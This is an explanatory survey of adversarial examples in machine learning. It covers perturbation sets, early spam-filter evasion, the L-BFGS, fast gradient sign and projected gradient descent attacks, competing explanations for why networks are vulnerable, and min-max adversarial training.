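# Adversarial Examples from l_p Perturbations and Word Substitutions, and the Perturbation Sets They Gave to Robust Training

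## What adversarial examples and perturbation sets are

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer has not changed. It might be a photograph with faint noise added, or a film review with a few words swapped for near-synonyms. We can easily check whether the model errs by running it, but deciding whether the correct answer has changed requires judging how people would read the altered input. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore require, in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, that an adversarial example still resemble a valid input to a human.

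Nobody can ask people that question about every alteration an attacker might try, so researchers decide in advance which alterations count. Work on images allowed only changes of small numerical size, and work on text allowed only substitutions from a list of similar words for each position. An input's perturbation set contains all the altered versions of it that the attacker may use.

### Classifiers, gradients and word embeddings

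A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) write an image classifier as f: ℝ^m → {1, …, k}, which maps m pixel values to one of k labels. The classifier's loss is a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss on a set of labelled examples.

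An attacker changes the input while keeping the model's parameters fixed. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input consists of m numbers, one for each pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. An attacker who can compute this gradient knows whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the loss.

For text, a language model first looks up each word in a table and replaces it with a vector of numbers, its word embedding. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) starts from vectors of 300 numbers per word. The loss has a gradient with respect to these vectors too, but a small step along it from the vector for "good" will almost certainly end at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. Pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, which is much of the reason research on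 images and text ended up with such different perturbation sets.

### Measuring the size of a change

Let r be the difference between the altered input and the original. The l_p norm of r is (|r_1|^p + … + |r_m|^p)^(1/p), so what counts as a large change depends on p. Two of the usual measures are limiting cases, l_0, which counts the entries that changed, and l_∞, which is the size of the largest single change. For example, if an attacker takes a three-pixel image with brightness between 0 and 1, raises the first pixel by 0.03, lowers the second by 0.03 and leaves the third alone, the change measures 2 in l_0 and 0.03 in l_∞.

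| Measure | What it computes | Value for (0.03, −0.03, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| l_0 | number of entries that changed | 2 |
| l_1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.06 |
| l_2 | straight-line distance: square root of the sum of squares | 0.042 |
| l_∞ | largest absolute change | 0.03 |

All inputs within a distance ε of the original form a ball of radius ε. In many dimensions, the balls of different norms differ greatly in shape. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 3,072 numbers. An l_∞ radius of 8/255 lets each number change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between its darkest and brightest values. This ball is a cube, and at its corners every number has changed by the full amount. The l_2 distance from the centre to a corner is (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74, but the distance to the middle of a face is only about 0.031.

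An l_2 ball would need that radius of 1.74 to contain the whole cube. It would then also contain an image in which three of the numbers had changed from 0 to 1, since that change has length √3, about 1.73. The cube excludes such a change, so a radius can't be interpreted without knowing the norm.

### The perturbation set and the assumption behind it

A perturbation set is any rule that assigns to each input x a collection B(x) of permitted versions, usually including x itself. For images, one such rule permits every version in an l_p ball around x whose pixel values stay in their legal range. For text, Jia and colleagues let each word be replaced independently with any word from its own list of similar words.

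A perturbation set need not involve a distance. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, gives the example of malware. An attacker can change the program only in ways that keep it working, such as inserting code that never runs, whereas the limit on image changes comes from what people can see.

A perturbation set is useful because every member is assumed to keep the original's correct label, so one human judgement about a review also labels all its variants. Jia and colleagues build this assumption into their notation, in which each member of the set pairs an altered text with the original text's label. Szegedy and colleagues make the same assumption for images when they write that imperceptibly tiny perturbations "do not normally change the underlying class".

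Szegedy and colleagues say only that the label "normally" stays the same, and Jia and colleagues choose substitutes that are likely to preserve it. Experiments with human readers and viewers are needed to check whether it does. If a set contains a review whose sentiment has flipped, a model that correctly changes its prediction is marked wrong, and training on that set teaches the model to ignore a difference that matters. A set can also be too narrow. Moving a photograph sideways by a pixel or two changes nothing for a viewer, but it can put the new image far outside a small l_p ball.

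### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is stricter because it counts an input only if the model gives the correct label for every member of that input's perturbation set. Jia and colleagues express this as a worst-case loss, which is the maximum over the set of a loss that is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The model is robust at an input exactly when this maximum is 0.

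Researchers cannot compute this maximum by trying every member of the perturbation set. An l_p ball contains too many images for any computer to check, and the median film review in the data of Jia and colleagues has 10^31 permitted versions. Researchers therefore estimate the maximum from below or above.

An attack searches the perturbation set around an input for an error. Finding one proves that the model is not robust at that input, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is, because a better search might have succeeded. The share of inputs that withstand an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and better attacks can only lower it. Wiyatno and colleagues describe several defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 that new attacks broke shortly afterwards. These defences had made the gradient hard to use without removing the errors.

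A proof computes an upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set, rather than examining members one at a time. If a loss that high would still mean a correct answer, no attack within the set can succeed on that input. The share of inputs with this guarantee is the certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on robust accuracy. This lower bound is often loose because the calculation allows for outcomes that no member of the set produces, so a model may well be robust at an input where the proof fails.

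Suppose a model labels 92 of 100 test images correctly. An attack finds errors in the perturbation sets of 40 of those images, and a proof rules out errors in the sets of another 45. Robust accuracy is then between 45% and 52%, because the remaining seven images have neither a known error nor a guarantee.

### What the attacker can see

The outcome of an attack also depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Biggio and Roli add a middle case, the grey box, where the attacker knows the type of model and the features it uses but has neither its parameters nor its training data. Such an attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the resulting inputs on the target. This works when adversarial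 examples transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another.

Biggio and Roli rightly doubt that black-box attackers know nothing. An attacker facing an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what sort of pictures it was trained on. They also describe white-box tests as an empirical upper bound on the damage an attack can do. That is reasonable for attackers who know less, but a white-box attacker with a better search could do more damage than the tests found.

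### Spam filters and other early work

Biggio and Roli trace the field of adversarial examples to work on text in 2004. They call it a misconception that the field began with images, which made adversarial examples famous from 2014 onwards. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), spam detectors were among the first uses of machine learning in security and therefore among the first to be attacked. Spammers misspelled suspicious words and added innocuous words to their messages.

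Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled the contest between a spammer and a spam filter as a game. Their filter was naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds the scores and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Each change costs the spammer, and each message that gets through earns 20 units, so at one unit per word the spammer can change up to 20 words without a loss. The spammer's best strategy is the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold.

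In one version of the game, the spammer could only add words. In another, the spammer could only replace words with their synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database, because the message still had to sell something. This second version was already a word-substitution attack, though it wasn't called one, and it relied on WordNet's synonyms without checking whether they suited the sentence.

The test data held 481 spam messages. With the penalty for blocking a legitimate message set at ten times the penalty for admitting spam, the filter missed 94 spam messages when they were unaltered, 408 after synonym swaps and all 481 after added words. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's changes. For each incoming message, it identifies the spam messages that an optimal spammer would have disguised in exactly that form and counts their probability as evidence of spam. This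 filter missed 164 after synonym swaps and 93 after added words. The gains are large, but they depend on each side knowing the other's penalties and on the spammer still planning against the old filter.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real spammers have no such knowledge. The spammers in their model could only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked, which is now called a black-box attack. They measured how far a disguised message was from the one the spammer wanted to send by a weighted sum of the absolute changes to each feature, in effect an l_1 distance. If the weights are equal and each feature records only whether a word is present, this distance is a count of changed words.

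Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can always get past linear filters of that kind with at most twice as many word changes as necessary. The number of queries this takes grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In their experiments, more than half of the disguises came within 17% of the minimum number of changes, but the median attack on naive Bayes still took 261,000 queries with a dictionary of 23,000 words.

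In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer must add to blocked messages to get them past two filters trained on Hotmail messages. Without querying the filter, a spammer could get half of the blocked spam past either one by adding 150 words or fewer to each message. With queries, about 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Retraining the filters on padded messages restored their performance, but the spammer in that trial kept using the old word lists. Lowd and Meek say they hope filters can be retrained faster than spammers find new words.

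In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained a linear classifier against an adversary who can set up to K features of each training example to zero. They chose the classifier to minimize its loss after the worst such deletion, which is easy to find because it removes the K features that contribute most to the correct answer. Training then becomes a quadratic program, which standard software can solve. Later work applied the same structure, minimizing a worst-case loss, to l_p balls.

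When they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits, the error of this classifier rose more slowly than that of an ordinary support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. These test deletions were random, so the comparison is weaker evidence about how the classifier would perform against a deliberate attacker. The label assumption can also fail. In one of their illustrations, a handwritten five looks much like a three after its 50 most informative pixels are deleted.

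*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) extended evasion methods from linear classifiers and a few related kinds to any classifier whose score has a gradient, including neural networks. The attacker tries to lower the score for "malicious" while staying within a distance d_max of the original sample. Each iteration moves the sample against the gradient, then returns it to the boundary of the permitted region if it has gone too far. The attack stops when the score no longer falls. Later iterative attacks on images used much the same loop.

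Biggio and colleagues propose that the distance should depend on the application. For spam, they suggest limiting the number of altered words so that the message keeps its meaning. For malicious PDF files, the attacker can only add content, because removing it is not feasible. They also found that plain descent tends to move the sample into regions with no training data, where the score is unreliable, so they added a term, which they call mimicry, that draws the sample towards known legitimate ones.

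Their main result was that PDF malware detectors are easy to evade. They also tried the method on handwritten digits. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) describes an image that any human would read as a 3 but a support vector machine classified as a 7. According to the same summary, the attack had little success against neural networks unless it used mimicry, which made it very successful when the attacker had complete knowledge of the model.

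## How small image perturbations were found to fool neural networks

Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the change and looked for the most damaging one. In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues instead chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce it. For every network and image they tried, they found a barely visible change that made the network err. They had expected networks that classified new photographs well to tolerate such small changes.

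### The search for the smallest change

Let x be an image whose m pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and let l be the chosen wrong label. The task is to find the change r that solves

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

An optimizer can't easily work with the condition f(x + r) = l, because a label switches abruptly and has no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty and minimized

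c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The loss here is computed for the wrong label l, and the weight c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalized. They solved this problem with box-constrained L-BFGS. L-BFGS is a standard method that uses recent gradients to estimate the function's curvature, and the box constraint keeps every pixel in its valid range.

If c is too high, the solution barely changes the image and the label stays the same, while a c that is too low makes the change larger than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore used a line search, solving the problem repeatedly with different values of c. They describe looking for the minimum c that yields the wrong label, but since c multiplies the size of the change, the closest image should come from the largest c that still yields that label.

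This procedure would find the smallest possible change if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the search may find a larger change than necessary. That change still fools the network, so its size is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Szegedy and colleagues reported the size of a perturbation as its average distortion per pixel, which is the l_2 norm of the change divided by √m, where m is the number of pixel values. For AlexNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, the average over 64 images was 0.0065. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. The network labelled all the altered photographs in their illustration, which they picked at random, "ostrich".

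They also attacked classifiers for MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Two ordinary neural networks fell to 0% accuracy at average distortions of about 0.06. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, roughly 16 times as large, made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, so the direction of the change evidently mattered far more than its size.

To see how a small change could have such a large effect, Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a difference between two inputs. A layer that computes max(0, Wx + b) stretches it by at most the largest singular value of the weight matrix W. The limits for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, leaving aside the layers that only normalize or pool values. They pointed out that a small limit would prove that no adversarial examples exist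 within some distance of an input, but a large one doesn't prove that any exist. The difference between two actual inputs may never be stretched that far. They suggested penalizing these limits in training.

### Transfer between models and training sets

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the altered images exploited quirks of a single network by giving the images they had made for each MNIST model to the other models. The table shows the error rates for four of their six models. Weight decay is a training penalty on large weights, with strength λ. The numbers in a network's name are the sizes of its layers.

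| Images altered for | Linear, λ = 0.0001 | Linear, λ = 1 | Network 100-100-10 | Network 200-200-10 | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 100% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 0.062 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 0.14 |
| Network 100-100-10 | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 0.058 |
| Network 200-200-10 | 38.2% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 0.065 |
| None (Gaussian noise) | 5.0% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.1 |
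| None (unaltered) | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The second linear classifier got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong, so its errors of 21% to 24% on images made for other models are little evidence of transfer. The two networks are a better test because they classified all the unaltered training images correctly. Images made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise never did. The higher rates of 47% and 48% come from images with more than twice the distortion.

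Szegedy and colleagues then split the 60,000 training digits in half and trained networks on each half. Test images altered to fool a network trained on one half caused an error rate of 5.9% in an identically built network trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for Gaussian noise of about the same size. When they scaled the changes up to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused only 2.7%. A network with a different architecture, trained on the same half as the first, misclassified 26.2% of the altered images before scaling and 98% after.

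Adversarial examples therefore transferred poorly between networks at the minimum distortion but well at slightly larger distortions. This makes sense if the networks have similar but not identical decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where the predicted label changes. The smallest change that fools one network moves the image just across that network's boundary, and a longer step in the same direction also crosses the other network's boundary.

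Szegedy and colleagues also mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data. A 100-100-10 network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They saw this improvement only when they also perturbed the outputs of the inner layers. The test images were unaltered, so the results show better clean accuracy but don't measure robustness.

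Their tentative explanation was that adversarial examples form "pockets" of extremely low probability. A test set would almost never contain one, yet nearly every test image would have one close by, just as every real number has rational numbers close to it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, constructed a classifier with this property. It labels positive irrational numbers and negative rational numbers "+", and all others "−". It separates positive from negative perfectly on numbers drawn at random, but every correctly classified number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin saw no reason why training should produce such a strange function.

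### The linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) doubted that different networks would share such finely scattered errors. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

Their argument starts from the precision of stored images. An image stored with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from dark to light. If every entry of a change η to an image x is smaller than that, a classifier should not respond differently to x and x + η. This condition limits how much each pixel changes but not how many pixels change, so the natural measure is the l_∞ norm, and the condition is written ‖η‖_∞ < ε.

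A linear classifier computes the score w·x, the sum of each pixel value times its weight. Changing the input by η changes the score by w·η. If each pixel can change by at most ε, an attacker raises the score the most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative, so η = ε sign(w). If the n weights have an average magnitude of m, the score rises by εmn. For the same limit on each pixel, the effect on the score therefore grows in proportion to n.

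For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, weights all of magnitude 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the worst-case perturbation shifts the score by 784 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 19.6. If the attacker chooses the signs at random, every pixel still changes by 0.25, but most of the effects cancel. The average shift is zero, with a standard deviation of √784 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The worst-case perturbation therefore moves the score 28 times as far as a typical random one with the same l_∞ and l_2 size.

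Many neural networks are nonlinear overall but built from piecewise linear units. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes positive values through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Engineers choose such units because they make networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this design also leaves networks open to attacks suited to linear models.

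### The fast gradient sign method

They tested the idea by treating the loss J as linear near the input. For a small change η,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇ₓJ(x),

where ∇ₓJ(x) is the gradient with respect to the input. The gradient now plays the part of the weight vector, so the worst change of l_∞ size ε is

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(x)).

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient calculation and one addition for each image, whereas the L-BFGS attack solves a series of optimization problems.

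On ImageNet photographs, a change of ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, was enough to alter the GoogLeNet network's answer. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, or about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, which is too large to justify by pixel precision. They argued instead that MNIST pixels are essentially "ink" or "no ink" and that people can easily read the altered digits.

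With perturbations of that size, a softmax classifier, a linear model for several classes, misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1. The photographs' pixel values had been rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε isn't directly comparable with an ε for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.

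A single step wouldn't work so well if the loss curved sharply around each image. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved one digit along the gradient-sign direction through a wide range of ε. The network's scores changed almost linearly with ε, and it misclassified the digit over broad, continuous ranges of ε. This is strong evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, scattered pockets, at least for the networks they tested.

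### Training on fast gradient examples

With examples this cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new ones at every step of training. They minimized the average of the loss on the original image and the loss on its altered version:

½ J(x, y) + ½ J(x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y).

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with labels y of −1 and 1, the method finds the exact worst-case perturbation. The attack reduces the margin y(w·x + b), which is positive for a correct answer, by ε‖w‖₁. Training on the worst case therefore minimizes the average of log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))). This resembles adding a penalty on ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but this penalty fades once the classifier is correct with high confidence, while an ordinary penalty keeps shrinking the weights.

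Training on altered digits reduced the maxout network's error on fast gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. A larger network trained this way averaged 0.782% error on unaltered test digits, compared with 0.94% for the original network without this training. The trained network was still confident when it misclassified altered digits, with an average confidence of 81.4%. It misclassified 19.6% of the altered digits made for the original network, while the original network misclassified 40.9% of those made for the trained one.

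As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size. Networks trained with a random +ε or −ε added to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of fast gradient examples, and those trained with noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε misclassified 90.4%. This is because random changes have little effect on the score, as in the worked example, so training rarely includes the changes an attacker would choose.

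The 17.9% error rate was measured against the same one-step attack that supplied the training examples. Robust accuracy was therefore at most 82.1%, and a more thorough search of the same l_∞ ball, such as projected gradient descent with its repeated small steps, could lower that bound.

### Does linearity explain transfer?

If the direction of a change matters more than its exact end point, an image altered to fool one model should also fool any other model whose gradient points roughly the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task have similar gradients because they all resemble the linear classifier for that task.

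Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether linearity explains why different models make the same mistakes, using altered digits that a maxout network had misclassified. When a softmax classifier also got a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near particular points, did so 54.3% of the time. The difference supports the linear explanation, but even the RBF network agreed with the maxout network far more often than random guessing would. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linearity explains a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

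The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of fast gradient examples, though with an average confidence of only 1.2%. It was also much less accurate on ordinary digits. Combining twelve maxout networks gave little protection, since an attack on the whole group produced an error rate of 91.1%. This counts against the idea that the errors are specific to each network and would average out.

### Boundary tilting

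Tanay and Griffin rejected the linear explanation, mainly because the score w·x is also a sum over n pixels. If the pixels and weights keep the same distribution as n grows, the score and the attacker's shift both grow in proportion to n, so the shift does not become larger relative to the score.

Tanay and Griffin tested this on images of 3s and 7s, which they enlarged from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, adding a little noise. Linear classifiers had a 2.7% error rate at both sizes. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took l_2 changes of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so 50 times as many dimensions made the classifier no easier to fool. However, enlarging an image adds pixels that mostly repeat their neighbours, so the experiment tested the effect of higher resolution but not of more detail.

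They also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and weight the pixels in the right half equally. The smallest change that brings an image to the classifier's boundary turns the right half grey, which people also see as halfway between the classes. A classifier that is linear in 10,000 dimensions therefore doesn't necessarily have adversarial examples.

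These objections don't affect the linear account's comparison between worst-case and random changes, whose ratio in the worked example is √n whatever the size of the original score. But the linear account doesn't explain why the boundary should lie so close to ordinary images.

Tanay and Griffin's explanation is that natural images occupy only a thin region of the space of possible pixel values, and a boundary can separate the classes correctly within that region while lying nearly parallel to it. A small change that moves an image out of the region then takes it across the boundary.

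Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a linear classifier can be made vulnerable to arbitrarily small perturbations without changing its scores on natural images. If u is a direction of length 1 in which natural images don't vary, so that u·x = 0 for all of them, then replacing the weights w with w′ = w + ku leaves every natural image's score unchanged, because w′·x = w·x + k(u·x) = w·x. But each image's distance to the decision boundary, ignoring a constant offset, becomes |w·x| / ‖w′‖, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

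Real data usually vary a little in every direction, but Tanay and Griffin show that tilting the boundary along a direction with very little variance barely changes how the data are classified. In one of their calculations, the variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Tilting the boundary along the second direction from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data.

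Tanay and colleagues then tilted the first layer of a neural network that read house numbers from street photographs. Its test accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median l_2 change needed to fool it fell from 1.5 to 0.067. Networks that are equally accurate on ordinary images can therefore differ greatly in robustness. The researchers tilted the layer deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training tilts boundaries this way.

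Tanay and Griffin suspected that overfitting causes adversarial examples, because a classifier that fits accidents of its training data will rely on directions in which the data barely vary. In their experiments with linear classifiers, stronger regularization, which limits overfitting, made the adversarial examples weaker. Earlier results from Szegedy and colleagues fit this pattern. When they raised the weight decay of their linear classifiers, the distortion needed to bring accuracy to 0% rose from 0.062 to 0.14, though test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

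*The dimpled Manifold Model* objects that Tanay and Griffin's mathematics covers only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions.

### Predictive but non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of the patterns behind adversarial examples are useful on new images, which would not be expected if overfitting caused adversarial examples. They define a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of −1 and 1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over images x is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive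 after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust.

A small example shows why an accurate classifier would rely on one. Suppose one measurement averages 1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second, independent measurement averages 0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second separates the classes better because its averages are two standard deviations from the midpoint, while the first's are only one. If both are normally distributed, the most accurate classifier gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 40. An attacker can then reverse the classifier's answer on a typical input by moving the second measurement by only 0.2.

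Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features in real images. For each training image, they picked a target class at random, made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network assigned the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. An image that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled images and tested it on the unaltered test set.

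On CIFAR-10, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Gabriel Goh replied that some visible information about the target class might have leaked into the altered images, and he found that this could account for a little of the accuracy. Another version of the experiment avoided this problem by giving every image of one class the same new label, so that the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7%, so the changes must have contained patterns that help classify ordinary images.

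Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A network trained on the resulting images with ordinary training had good accuracy and considerable robustness.

Ilyas and colleagues also attribute transfer to models learning the same non-robust features from similar data. They trained five kinds of network on the consistently relabelled images, and adversarial examples from the original network more often fooled the networks that did better on the normal test set. But Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and from which a new network can't learn to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes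 too.

This account resembles boundary tilting more than the dispute over overfitting suggests. In both, the classifier gives a large weight to a direction in which the data vary little. If that direction carries no information about the label, regularization can remove the weakness without reducing accuracy. If it does, as the relabelling experiment indicates, a robust classifier may have to give up some accuracy. Tanay and Griffin had allowed for this second case in their classification of adversarial examples.

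Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, dispute the claim that people can't make sense of these patterns. They averaged the adversarial changes for each image over 270 networks and several noisy copies of the image. Twelve people shown only the averaged changes identified the original object about 81% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The averaged changes also reduced the accuracy of other networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Averaging keeps what the changes for different networks have in common, so the results apply more to changes that transfer between networks than to those that fool only one.

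### Random networks and overlapping features

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a network can be vulnerable without any training, a possibility that none of these explanations addresses. Their proof is for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. It assumes that the network has two possible outputs and random weights. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step on the input reverses the output with a probability of at least 95%.

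The length of that step doesn't grow with the number of inputs d. The input's l_2 norm grows like √d, provided that most of its values aren't close to zero, so the change becomes smaller relative to the input as images get larger. The change generally can't be reduced by more than a constant factor and still be enough. An earlier proof, in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025), required a larger change and didn't show how to find it.

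The proof makes the linear argument precise. With high probability, the output of a random network is at most some constant a in size, its gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3 along any path of that length, and following it moves the output by at least 4a/3. This exceeds a, so the output changes sign. Daniely and Mehalel use a more technical version of this reasoning for the single step.

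The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that don't increase too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness assumption excludes ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result to hold for it. The largest limitation is that the theorem covers random networks, while real networks are trained. A random network's output isn't correct to begin with, so the theorem shows that the output is sensitive to small changes but not how much of that sensitivity remains after training.

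A more recent hypothesis is that adversarial vulnerability can come from superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The directions for different concepts then overlap, so a change aimed at one also disturbs others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show in artificial settings that this interference is enough to make a network vulnerable, and they present it as a complement to the older explanations. As of July 2026, *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists linearity, non-robust features and the shape of decision boundaries together as explanations.

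Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, they could control either superposition or robustness by changing the other. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they showed only that adversarial training affects superposition, so the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes from the toy models.

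## Training a network against every perturbation within an l_p ball

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network on the output of a single attack, so it was unclear how it would fare against others. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) first fixed the perturbation set, meaning the changes an attacker may make, then looked for model parameters that keep the loss low for all of them.

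### The min-max objective

Let θ be the model's parameters, S the set of permitted changes and L(θ, x + δ, y) the loss on image x, with correct label y, after a change δ. Mądry and colleagues chose θ to

minimize E_(x,y) [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization is the attacker's task of finding the permitted change that most increases the loss on one image. E averages this worst-case loss over images and labels, and the outer minimization adjusts θ to reduce the average. Suppose an image has three permitted changes, with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 3. Training on changes picked at random reduces their average loss, 1.1, while the min-max objective uses only the largest loss, 3.

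The radius ε, which earlier work used to limit how far an attack could go, here defines the range of perturbations the model must withstand. If S is the l_∞ ball of radius 8/255 and the average worst-case loss is close to zero, then almost no image has a perturbation in S that fools the network, whichever algorithm the attacker uses. A defender can therefore train the network against the whole ball without listing every possible attack.

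Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max structure to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions from 1939 onwards, and Globerson and Roweis had already used it to make a classifier robust to deleted features. The worst deletion was easy to find because their classifier was linear, but nobody knows how to compute the maximum loss over an l_p ball exactly for a deep network. The fast gradient sign method approximates this maximum by treating the loss as linear, and training on the resulting examples approximately solves the min-max problem.

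Any such approximation weakens the guarantee, because the objective requires robustness to every change in S and training ensures a low loss only on the changes that the attack finds.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner maximization. It takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, x^t, y)) ).

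Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result to the nearest point in the permitted set. The steps increase the loss, which is "descent" on the negative of the loss. For an l_∞ ball, Π clips each number to within ε of its original value. Implementations also keep each number between 0 and 1.

For example, a pixel might start at 0.50, with a radius of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. If the gradient stays positive, the first four steps bring the pixel to 0.5078, 0.5157, 0.5235 and 0.5314. The fourth value is the boundary, since 8/255 is about 0.0314. If the gradient is still positive, a fifth step would reach 0.5392, so the projection clips it back to 0.5314. If the gradient has turned negative, the fifth step takes the pixel to 0.5235.

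The fast gradient sign method would have moved this pixel to 0.5314 in one step. The two methods differ on pixels whose gradient changes sign along the way, because a single step cannot account for how the other pixels have moved.

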